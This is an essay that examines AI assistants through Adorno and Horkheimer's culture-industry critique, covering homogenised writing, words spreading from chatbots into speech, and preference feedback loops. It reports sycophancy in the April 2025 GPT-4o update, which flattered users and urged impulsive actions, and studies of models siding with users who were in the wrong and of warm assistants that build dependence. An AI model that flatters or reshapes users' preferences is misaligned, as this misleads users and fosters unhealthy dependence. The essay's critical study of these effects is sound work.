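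Standardised suggestions also change some people's writing more than others'. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and then write an email asking their boss for leave. About half of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions cut the Indians' writing time by 35% and the Americans' by 30%. They also raised the average similarity between Indian and American texts from 0.48 to 0.54, mostly because the Indian texts became more American. A program correctly identified which country a leave request came from 83% of the time when the writers had no suggestions, and 60% of the time when they did.

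The essays illustrate those numbers. Without suggestions, Indian participants wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, or about making biryani in the Malabar style with nutmeg. With suggestions, they described Diwali as a time of "happiness and warmth" and biryani as having "rich flavors and spices". The first food the assistant suggested was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians who wrote unaided named sushi as their favourite food, but three essays by the 36 who had help did. Agarwal and colleagues rightly treat this result as too small to prove a change of preference. Some participants may also have accepted the suggestion just to finish sooner, as they might have done in any paid survey.

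AI editing can have the same effect as AI suggestions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) used 86 essays from 2021, before ChatGPT, together with expert comments and the writers' own revisions. When different language models revised the same drafts in response to the same comments, they all moved the essays in a common direction, well away from the human revisions.

Not every experiment finds a change in style. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI put a good deal of its text into their essays, but the effects on length, readability and variety of vocabulary were small and could have been due to chance. Those measures would not detect whether two essays made the same argument in different words, but the results suggest that using an assistant does not necessarily make a writer's style less varied. The Indian participants'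 vocabulary became more varied with suggestions, though their subject matter became more generic.

### Model words in human speech

Near the end of the chapter, Adorno and Horkheimer wrote that the culture industry coloured its audience's language and gestures "even in fine nuances which cannot yet be explained experimentally". They thought they could hear this in how people chose their words on the telephone, but in 1944 they had no way to check. Researchers now have recordings of millions of conversations and know fairly exactly when a new influence, consumer AI assistants, arrived.

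Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, identified words that ChatGPT favoured by having it edit human texts and counting the words it added. "Delve" was near the top. They then searched 824,634 podcast episodes, screened for unscripted talk to exclude people reading out a chatbot's text. They estimated how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed the same course before its launch. In science and technology podcasts, the actual use of "delve" was about 44% above that estimate between 13 and 18 months after the launch. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The use of "delve" did not rise in sports podcasts.

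A smaller study provides weaker evidence in the same direction. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22 million words of podcast talk from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six became less common, while synonyms such as "explore" and "examine" showed no overall trend. Only five of the increases were statistically significant, and Anderson and colleagues leave open whether exposure to AI caused them.

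To isolate the cause, Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. It said "mug" to some players and "cup" to others, and did the same with other pairs of words. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. Adorno and Horkheimer thought nobody could yet explain this kind of nuance by experiment. The test came minutes after the game, so it can't show how long the habit lasts.

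The mechanism is ordinary, however, since people pick up words from each other to a similar degree. The new element is that a single assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people, which Yakura and colleagues compare to early broadcasting. Borrowing a word is also much less significant than borrowing a taste or opinion, and saying "mug" does the speaker no harm.

Later events fit the theory less well. By mid-2024 people were joking about "delve" as a sign of AI writing, and its use in speech fell below the level expected without ChatGPT. OpenAI's later models also used it less. Adorno and Horkheimer believed that consumers go on using the industry's products "even though they see through them". Here, many people seem to have seen through a word and stopped using it. But the use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less mockery, has stayed elevated. People can resist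 an influence if they notice it, but 97% of participants in the experiment did not.

### Personalisation and pseudo-individuality

The most obvious objection to calling assistants a culture industry is that they respond to their users. Adorno and Horkheimer contrasted the telephone, which let each subscriber participate actively, with radio, which turned everyone into listeners to the same programmes. "No machinery of rejoinder has been devised", they wrote, but an assistant provides one. A user who dislikes a metaphor can ask for another, and an assistant with a memory can learn her preference. It can adapt to her in particular, so it doesn't need to sort her into an income group.

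An assistant's adaptation to its user may be shallow. Two people who miss a deadline might each ask an assistant to write an apology to a client. One assistant has stored that its user has a sick child, and the other that its user likes short sentences, so the emails look quite different. But both admit the delay, give a reason, propose a new date and thank the client for being patient. The personal touches are accurate, and either could be moved to the other email without changing its structure. This is pseudo-individuality in the exact sense, though it may also just be how competent apologies are written.

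The experiments described so far offer evidence for both possibilities but can't settle the matter, because none of them tested an assistant with a long memory of its user. When models reworded a story, the measured variety between stories rose a little while the plots stayed the same, so an assistant could sound different to each user while saying much the same thing. But when a person supplied the plan, real variety remained after all the models' later changes to the text. An assistant's memory of a user's projects, jokes and grudges might work like such a plan.

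People's sense of having contributed is not a good guide to how individual the result is. In the story experiment, Li and colleagues asked people how much they had contributed creatively, and the answers did not differ reliably between roles. Those who had only commented felt about as involved as those who had planned, although their stories were as alike as those produced without any human involvement. They may have been thinking of quality, and their stories did get the highest average rating. Some users do notice a loss. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, participants who relied heavily on AI said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice.

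A better test would ask a few hundred people who have used an assistant with memory for a year to put the same open question to it, such as how to spend a free Saturday, from their own accounts. Researchers would then ask the same question from new accounts with no history. They would remove names, places and other personal facts from the answers and have readers group them by main idea. If the personal accounts produced no more distinct ideas than the new ones, memory would be changing only the wording and personal details. Embeddings alone could not show this, because they also reflect differences in wording.

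The researchers could also give each person two answers, one written for her and one written for a stranger, with the stranger's details replaced by hers. If she couldn't tell which was written for her, the parts would be interchangeable, as Adorno and Horkheimer said of films. The charge of pseudo-individuality would fail for that use of the assistant if she could tell, and if her plans also stayed as different from other people's as they had been a year earlier.

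Even a shallow adaptation can be useful. An assistant that remembers a user's nut allergy may change only one ingredient in a recipe it gives to everybody, but that change matters more to the user than the rest of the recipe.

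## Demand shaped by the supplier

A company accused of selling everyone the same thing can reply that people keep buying it. The film and radio business made this defence in Adorno and Horkheimer's day, claiming that people accepted its standards easily because those standards came from consumers' needs. Adorno and Horkheimer called the result a "circle of manipulation and retroactive need". A retroactive need is a demand that the supplier helped to create and then cites as the reason for supplying it.

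Suppose a radio station plays the same ten songs every day for a month and then asks its listeners what they want to hear. The ten songs come top, and the manager can truthfully say that he plays what people ask for. To find out how much of the demand the repetition created, someone would have to run the same poll in a similar town where people had heard each song only once. If 60% of listeners ask for a song in the first town and 20% in the second, the repetition created about two-thirds of the demand. Adorno and Horkheimer made no such comparison.

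Horkheimer and Adorno accepted that the demand was real. They wrote that the public "ostensibly and actually" favours the system, but that its attitude "is a part of the system and not an excuse for it". The manager can't use the poll to justify the playlist if the playlist produced the preferences the poll measured. He could still argue that the songs are good, and the 20% who would have asked for them anyway support his case. The argument therefore rules out his easiest excuse but doesn't show that he did anything wrong.

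### The counterfeited customer

Adorno suggested how the circle starts in "Service to the customer", a short piece from *Minima Moralia* (1951), which Verso Books has reprinted as *Theodor Adorno on the culture industry's mimetic regression*. He wrote that the industry "counterfeits" its customers' reactions more than it adapts to them, by "behaving as if it were itself a customer". He compared film-makers to adults who give a child a dubious present while making the delighted noises they hope to hear from the child. Enthusiastic title music expresses that delight before anything has happened on screen. A more familiar example is the laughter track on a television comedy, which supplies the audience's reaction along with the joke.

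Adorno thought this worked because people are inclined to copy, and because the performance makes it look as if everyone already agrees. But he added that the industry in a stable society "can indeed count on such agreement" and mostly repeats it. This concession is awkward for the theory, because if the audience agreed before the film began, that film did not create the demand, and Adorno would need to show that earlier films had.

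In *Culture Industry Reconsidered*, a radio talk from 1963, Adorno rejected the slogan that the customer is king. He called the customer the industry's object, and the masses "not the measure but the ideology of the culture industry". He granted that the industry could hardly exist without adapting to the public, but objected that it treats people's present outlook as fixed, reinforces it, and ignores how it might change. On this view, frequent customer surveys are weak evidence that a company serves its customers, since it can also study them for its own benefit.

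The 1944 chapter had ended with consumers who see through the industry's products and use them anyway, and in the talk Adorno also tried to explain why. He thought people want a deception "which is nonetheless transparent to them" because they sense that life without these satisfactions would be intolerable. If he was right, explaining to people how a product works would not make them want it less, because they already know.

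When people see through a product but keep using it, there is often a simpler explanation than manipulation. A woman may know that her AI assistant flatters her and keep it because it is good at spreadsheets. One test would be to offer her a rival that gives the same help without the flattery. She should switch readily if she was only tolerating the flattery, but find reasons to stay if she had come to depend on it. Without a test like this, any reaction can be taken as support for Adorno's theory, since contented customers count as manipulated and sceptical ones as seeing through the product but using it anyway. Adorno admitted that research had not yet produced "an airtight case" about the effects of particular products, and thought an imaginative experiment might. He still assumed the effect "without hesitation", on the grounds that steady drops hollow the stone.

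### The loop in an assistant

Developers have themselves described much of the corresponding circle in AI assistants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model using several "reward signals" that score its answers, including on whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. Before releasing a new version, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how they use it.

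| Stage | Status |
|---|---|
| People's choices and ratings train a preference model, which stands in for the customer | Documented |
| Developers train the assistant to score well with it | Documented |
| The company tests the new version on some users and takes their approval into account | Documented at OpenAI |
| Users' tastes move towards what the assistant supplies | Mostly inferred |
| Users' later ratings return as training data | Documented at OpenAI in 2025 |
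| Those ratings carry the changed tastes with them | Inferred |

The preference model is a stand-in customer in a more literal sense than Adorno had in mind, since it scores answers that no person will ever read. It differs from a laughter track because developers fit it to choices that people made, and users never see its scores, so they can't imitate them. Suggested follow-up questions, which some assistants print under an answer as if the user had thought of them, are closer to the adult's delighted noises. Someone who has asked how to descale a kettle can tap "Which kettle should I buy?", which adds a question she didn't write to the conversation.

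The fourth stage matters most because without it the loop only reflects what people already wanted. Yakura and colleagues showed that people pick up a chatbot's words within minutes, but coming to prefer a kind of answer is a bigger change, and there is much less evidence for it.

A simple model with invented numbers shows what would follow if tastes did move. Suppose each user has a preferred level of warmth in an answer, from 0 to 10, and that with every update this preference moves a fifth of the way towards what the assistant supplies. Let $x_t$ be the average preference at update $t$ and $a_t$ the warmth supplied, which overshoots the average by an amount $b$:

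$$a_t = x_t + b, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.2\,(a_t - x_t) = x_t + 0.2\,b$$

If the company matches the average, $b$ is zero and the average never moves. If it overshoots by 1 point, the average rises by 0.2 points with each update, or 2 points after ten. The gap between what people want and what they get stays at 1 point, so ratings that depend on that gap would stay level, and the company would see no sign that tastes had changed.

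An assistant can end up warmer than people want because a rater may prefer the warmer of two answers without wanting every answer to be that warm, just as a taster may prefer the sweeter of two sips without wanting a whole can.

Users would also become more alike, even with no overshoot. If everyone receives the average, each person's distance from it shrinks by a fifth with every update, and about a tenth of the original distance remains after ten updates. Satisfaction would rise because more people would want what the company was already supplying. This would be a retroactive need, even if nobody at the company intended it. The effect would be weaker if the assistant adapted to each user, or if users grew tired of warmth, as many people grew tired of the word "delve".

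### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has published two accounts of a mistake it made by relying on users' approval. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were then using each week. By Sunday 27 April it saw that the model was too sycophantic, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI also found that it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

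In its second account, from 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The assessment was early and the changes were made together, so the clicks probably contributed to the sycophancy but may not have been enough to cause it alone.

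OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead anyway "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later called this "the wrong call" and said that interpreting user feedback correctly was its own responsibility, which comes close to accepting that the public's favour is no excuse.

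The episode gives less support to the idea of retroactive need. People liked agreement long before ChatGPT, so OpenAI amplified an existing want rather than creating one during a few days with a flattering model. The public also didn't stay favourable, since OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". The people who complained may not have been the ones who had approved, but the pattern also fits people preferring agreeable answers when they judge them one at a time.

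Afterwards OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when user tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, pay more attention to its expert testers, let some users try releases early, and give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". Measuring satisfaction later helps if people come to regret what they approved in the moment, but it makes the measurement worse if they adapt, because someone asked after a year has had a year to get used to the product.

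### Advertising and shopping in late 2026

Advertising gives a company a more direct interest in what its users want. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began showing ads in February 2026 to adults in the United States on its free plan and on Go, its cheaper subscription. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and ads were available in 89 countries.

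EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that annualized advertising revenue rose from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday. A rate measured just after a shopping peak may not last. OpenAI expected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so advertising was still a small part of the business.

To place an ad in ChatGPT, a business writes "context hints" describing the conversations where its product might be relevant, and sets a maximum bid. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends starting at $3 to $5 per click. The software that picks the ads runs separately from the software that writes the answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that the ad software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings to find possible matches,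 and a language model interprets the chat and proposes candidate ads.

An auction then decides between the eligible ads. In an ordinary second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the amount of the second-highest bid. OpenAI also weights bids by relevance, so a lower bid can win if the ad fits the conversation better. For example, if each bid were multiplied by a relevance score, a $3 bid with a score of 0.8 would beat a $5 bid with a score of 0.4. The winning ad appears below the answer.

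Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers can't see the queries the system writes, and that OpenAI has no plans to tell them which prompts led to their ads. This helps keep conversations private, but it also makes it hard for anyone outside OpenAI to check whether an ad met a want the user had stated or one the system had guessed.

OpenAI argues that ads help people find things that fit their needs, "including options they might not have found otherwise". Such an ad could lead to a useful discovery, or it could create a need that people then think they had all along. In one of the company's examples, someone researching recipes sees an ad for meal kits. She may have been hoping to spend less time on dinner, or she may have been looking forward to cooking until the ad made it seem like a chore. Adorno and Horkheimer accepted that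 advertising in a competitive market had once informed buyers and "made choice easier". They thought it had stopped doing so as large firms closed the market to outsiders, but it is hard to describe a system with 100,000 advertisers as closed.

OpenAI separates ads from ChatGPT's answers and keeps them away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. Users on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. Critics doubt that the separation will last. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users can't check whether the company has adjusted an answer to favour a product, and that advertisers won't be content with a labelled box for long. OpenAI has said it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced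 ads with pictures, and its illustration shows them on the screen while ChatGPT is generating an image. None of this is evidence that an advertiser has changed an answer.

An honest answer can still shape demand. If a new runner asks what to look for in a shoe, and ChatGPT tells her that cushioning matters most, she will judge the shoe advertised below the answer by its cushioning. Nobody has paid for that advice, and it may well be right, but it comes from the company that sells the ad space below it.

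Other companies set different limits on advertising. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), as of May 2026 Google could show ads above and below AI Overviews, the summaries it adds to search results, and in some markets inside them. Microsoft showed ads in its Copilot assistant. An ad inside a summary is closer to what Adorno and Horkheimer saw in *Life* and *Fortune*, where they thought a reader glancing quickly could hardly tell the advertising from the articles. Meta has announced that it will use people's conversations with its AI to target ads on its social networks, except in the UK, the EU and South Korea. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) notes Meta's promise to exclude sensitive subjects such as health, and questions how the company will apply it.

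Assistants have also begun to sell things without ads. ChatGPT recommends products when people ask for them, and Southern's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (2026) found that more of its picks were coming from product feeds, the lists of goods and prices that merchants supply. In June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) described a plan to let agents pay for goods within limits set by the user, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted shops. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) followed in November. Once the user approves a purchase, an agent can now complete it without access to their card details. Barlow's *ChatGPT can now buy things using your credit card* (2026) noted that this was at first available only to adults in the United States on the Pro plan.

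A purchase costs the user money, so it is better evidence that she wants something than a thumbs-up is. But approving a purchase that an agent has already researched takes less effort than shopping for it herself. If the assistant also helped her decide what to look for, the purchase doesn't show that she wanted the product before she asked.

### Replies, results and rivals

Unlike radio listeners, users of an AI assistant can answer back. They can give ChatGPT a standing instruction not to flatter them, or ask it for the best case against OpenAI's advertising. Adorno and Horkheimer had an answer to this sort of objection. They thought Hollywood forgave Orson Welles for breaking its rules because people saw his offences as calculated, which confirmed the rules. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT's criticism of OpenAI would only make the company look tolerant. Perhaps it does, but it might also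 persuade a user to cancel her subscription, and a defender of the theory shouldn't count that as a success for the company.

A more practical limit is that when a user explains in three sentences why an answer was too gushing, her explanation changes the answers she gets but not necessarily anyone else's. A thumbs-down might help to change the model for everybody, but it conveys almost nothing about her reasons.

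Many uses of an assistant also have a result that someone can check. A developer can test whether a program sorts invoices by date, and reward the assistant for working code without asking whether anyone likes it. Films can't be tested for correctness in this way. The comparison with the culture industry is therefore weak for code and arithmetic, and stronger for apologies, advice and companionship, where approval may be the only measure. Even for code, the test doesn't show whether the user needs the program. An app that reminds its owner to drink water every twenty minutes can work perfectly even if she doesn't need reminding.

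Competition might also break the circle, though it protects people better from a product they dislike than from one they have learned to like. Adorno and Horkheimer thought the rivalry between car makers was largely an illusion, but the companies that make assistants differ in ways users can see. Someone who dislikes ads in ChatGPT can pay for a plan without them or try another assistant. A company that flatters its users until they find it tiresome risks losing them to a plainer rival. But companies gain customers by offering what people favour at the time. If a year of warm answers has taught users to find plain ones cold, the plainer rival will lose customers and have a reason to become warmer.

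### The active audience

The best-known objection to the culture industry thesis is that audiences are not so easy to train. The cultural theorist Stuart Hall made this case in a 1973 paper on television, later known as "Encoding/decoding". He argued that the makers of a programme give it a meaning but can't guarantee that viewers will take it that way. Some viewers accept the intended meaning, others understand it but reject it, and many negotiate, accepting the general message while making exceptions for their own circumstances. Hall's example of negotiating was a worker who agrees that everyone must accept lower pay to fight inflation but still goes on strike for a rise.

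Later researchers asked audiences directly how they understood what they watched. David Morley showed episodes of the BBC programme *Nationwide* to 29 groups and published the results in 1980. Bank managers and apprentices mostly accepted the programme's view of events, while shop stewards rejected it. Some groups of black students found it so remote from their lives that they hardly engaged with it. The apprentices and the shop stewards were both working class, so class alone did not determine how people understood the programme.

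For *Reading the Romance* (1984), Janice Radway talked to women in an American town who read many romance novels. The plots were fairly standard, but many of the women valued reading as time their husbands and children could not claim. Adorno would have learned little about this by analyzing the novels. Radway also worried that, by giving readers a break, the books might help them put up with their marriages. This is close to Marcuse's idea that satisfying a need can keep a bad arrangement going.

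Much of this also applies to assistants. People ignore an assistant's advice, rewrite its drafts and use it for purposes its makers never planned. A critic who studies only the assistant's answers will miss this, just as a critic who only watched *Nationwide* would have missed how the shop stewards responded to it.

But Hall's viewers were responding to a fixed programme. A shop steward could not change the broadcast by shouting at the television, but he could discuss it the next morning with colleagues who had seen the same thing. An assistant responds to his objections and sometimes gives way, so he may find it easier to get an answer he agrees with. His colleagues would each have had a different conversation, however, so he may find it harder to learn what the assistant tells other people.

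The objection is also about how people interpret a product, while retroactive need is about whether they keep asking for it. When Ien Ang, a scholar based in the Netherlands, collected letters about the American soap opera *Dallas* in the early 1980s, some viewers wrote that they enjoyed it because they found it ridiculous. They had seen through the programme, and they don't seem to have suffered the self-loathing that Adorno expected. They would still have counted in the audience figures just as its most devoted fans did.

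## What users' satisfaction shows about their needs

Ratings of an AI assistant, like the audience figures for *Dallas*, don't record people's reasons. Using the assistant may also change the tastes people rate it by, which further weakens the ratings as evidence of their needs.

### Two assistants and a month of use

Suppose the office worker can choose between two assistants before she has used either. One, a ghostwriter, turns a line of instructions into a finished email. The other, a questioner, asks what she wants the recipient to understand and leaves the writing to her. Going by the descriptions, she rates the ghostwriter 4 out of 10 and the questioner 7. The company then gives each assistant to a large group of people who share her tastes. After a month, the ghostwriter's users rate it 9 and the questioner's users rate it 8.

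Let $x$ be the assistant, $t$ a user's tastes beforehand, $t'(x)$ her tastes after a month with $x$, and $u$ the rating she gives. Her initial judgment is $u(x, t)$, which favours the questioner. A company that goes by satisfaction at the end of the month looks for the assistant that maximises

$$u(x, t'(x))$$

and picks the ghostwriter. The assistant appears twice in this formula, once as the product people rate and once as an influence on how they rate it. The company can raise the score by improving the product or by changing its customers, and the score doesn't show which it has done.

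The rise from 4 to 9 doesn't prove that the office worker's tastes changed, either. The worker had never used a ghostwriter and may have guessed wrong about how good its emails would be. Letting people try it for a day could test this. If they rate it 9 that evening, they have probably learned something about the ghostwriter. If the rating climbs slowly over the month, habit or a change of taste is more likely, though they might also be getting better at using it.

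An obvious remedy is to ask people who know both products. The company has only two of the ratings this requires, the 9 and the 8. The other ratings in the table are also invented, and an added column covers having no assistant.

| Whose tastes | Ghostwriter | Questioner | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using either | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| After a month with the ghostwriter | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| After a month with the questioner | 3 | 8 | 4 |

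Here each group prefers the assistant it has used, so the result of the comparison depends on which group the company asks. Giving everyone a month with each assistant would help, but the more recent month might influence their answers more, and someone who has not written an email for four weeks may find the assistant that asks questions harder work than she would have before.

None of these judgments is neutral. Relying on the initial judgment leaves the decision to the person who knows least about the products, and by that standard the girl in the earlier example might never have started the violin. Relying on the final one means counting any change in the user as a success if she ends up content. A comparative judgment is better informed than the initial one and less shaped by a single product than the final one, but the person making it still has tastes that one product or the other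 has helped to form.

### Which self an assistant should satisfy

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked this problem out formally. Their model follows an AI system and a user through a series of steps. At each step there is a situation $s$, an action $a$ by the system, and a "cognitive state" $\theta$, which covers the user's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The action can change the situation and the cognitive state. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so a user may score the same event differently before and after the system has influenced her. Over $H$ steps, the system tries to maximise

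$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

and everything depends on which $\theta$ the designer puts in. It could be the user's state at the start, at the end, or at each moment as it passes.

Their example is a man called Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he scores it at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who scores each later one at +100. Leaving him alone scores 0. If the system adds up the scores he gives at each step, converting him totals 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so it converts him whenever it has at least three steps. A system that goes by his final view converts him even if it has only one step, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion.

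Going by Bob's initial view protects him only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the system will keep him one, and will pull him back if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one.

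Bob's scores don't show whether an influence is corrupting or educating. They could be the same if the example used violin practice, which a child hates in the first week and loves from then on, instead of conspiracy theories. Most people would then want the system to exert the influence. Carroll and colleagues make the same observation about their own examples and conclude that the designer has to bring in a view about which influences are legitimate.

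Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the user that it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. In the table above, the questioner passes because it beats having no assistant in all three rows. The ghostwriter fails because the people who have used neither would rather have no assistant. If the ghostwriter's users rated the questioner at 1 rather than 5, neither product would pass. Carroll and colleagues accept that, under this test, the system will often have to do nothing.

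They compare ordinary training on human feedback to the final-view objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. The comparison is loose, because a rater spends a few minutes with an answer and her choice doesn't show what a month of such answers would do to her. As a judgment of that month, her choice is closer to the office worker's first guess.

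### Four weeks with a warm assistant

The formal work shows what could happen to people's tastes, but only an experiment can show whether it does. Adorno thought a well-designed experiment might succeed better than "the powerful financial interests concerned would find comfortable". Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) have come close to running such an experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

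Kirk and colleagues varied one trait, which they call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking assistant jokes, simulates emotions, claims to have had experiences, confides in the user and shows an interest in the friendship. The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to this behaviour. They built five versions of the model, from very cold to very warm, by adding the direction to make its answers warmer or subtracting it to make them colder. This method is more reliable than a written instruction, which a participant might get the model to ignore.

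They ran two randomised trials with 3,534 people in all. In the main one, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether each person discussed personal matters or British policy debates, and whether the assistant could draw on earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

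After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the assistant was on a scale from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones on the first day, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth session. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful. Throughout, they preferred a moderately warm assistant, since the warmest one put them off.

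Only half of this result fits the idea that users' tastes move towards whatever the company supplies. People with cold assistants came to like what they had, but people with warm assistants came to like warmth less, when they should have liked it more if the idea were right. At least for this trait, a company would get a less favourable picture of its warm assistant by asking users after a month than by asking them on the first day.

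The results for attachment were the opposite. Psychologists distinguish wanting, the urge to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure taken in it. One can occur without the other, as in a gambler who keeps playing the machines but no longer enjoys them. Kirk and colleagues used sadness at the end of conversations, or separation distress, as their main sign of wanting. It was 6 points higher among people with warm assistants. It rose by about 2 points a week in every group, and slightly faster in the warm ones, though most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their assistant. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood by the assistant.

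People with warm assistants also ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after allowing for how inclined they were at the start. In the trial with one conversation, the difference a month later was about 1 point and could have been due to chance. This comparison serves the same purpose as the one-day test of the ghostwriter. If people had only discovered that AI companionship was better than they expected, one conversation might have been enough. The clear increase came only with repeated use, which suggests that the use itself was forming the want. Kirk and colleagues warn of "self-reinforcing cycles of demand", which is close to what Adorno and Horkheimer meant by retroactive need.

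They also sorted people into four groups by whether their wanting and liking had gone up or down. Both rose for 45%, and 23% wanted the assistant more while liking it less. The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because everyone had to be in one of the groups and small random changes in a person's ratings could put her in this one. The comparison between the warm and cold versions is more informative. For every 23 people who had a warm assistant instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. When the warm assistant also talked about personal matters, it was about one extra person in every 11.

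Four weeks of these conversations did not measurably improve participants' emotional or social health. Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, and the sample was large enough to make a sizeable effect in either direction unlikely. People with warm assistants felt a little better straight after a conversation, but that benefit shrank over the month. Participants who discussed their personal lives ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues think the personal conversations probably took the place of something more useful rather than doing harm themselves.

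Whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations made little difference to most of these results. More surprisingly, among people whose assistant remembered nothing, the warm versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the cold ones. This is a clear example of pseudo-individuality, because people took the friendly manner as a response to themselves even though it was the same for everyone who had that version.

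The participants had agreed to talk to an assistant every weekday, so the trial shows the effects of regular contact, not how many people would choose it. The model is now old, and the trial lasted only a month. Still, in answer to Adorno, a product of this kind can make people want more of it without making them better off, though for most people the effect over four weeks is small.

### Agreement and its effect on other people

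A user may also come to expect more agreement than other people give her. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

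They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with an assistant that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who got endorsement were about a point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the assistant more and were 13% more inclined to come back to it. Many called the agreeable assistant "objective" or "fair".

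Users in this experiment would have given a thumbs-up to the assistant that left them less willing to make peace. But Cheng and colleagues had no neutral assistant for comparison. The disapproving assistant may have caused some of the difference by making its users more contrite than they would otherwise have been. The researchers report that they tried neutral answers and found that people often took them as approval.

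Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral assistant by running each answer through a second step that removed anything approving. In a test with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less than a neutral one did. This doesn't directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, who asked people how right they themselves had been, but it suggests that agreement does less harm when the alternative is impartiality rather than criticism.

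In their main study, which lasted three weeks, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant discussed a personal matter with it in 12 sessions. By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent just as much time with others. The gap between how well they felt understood by other people and by the assistant was also smaller, at 0.13 points against 0.56 in the neutral group, and this accounted statistically for much of the difference in satisfaction.

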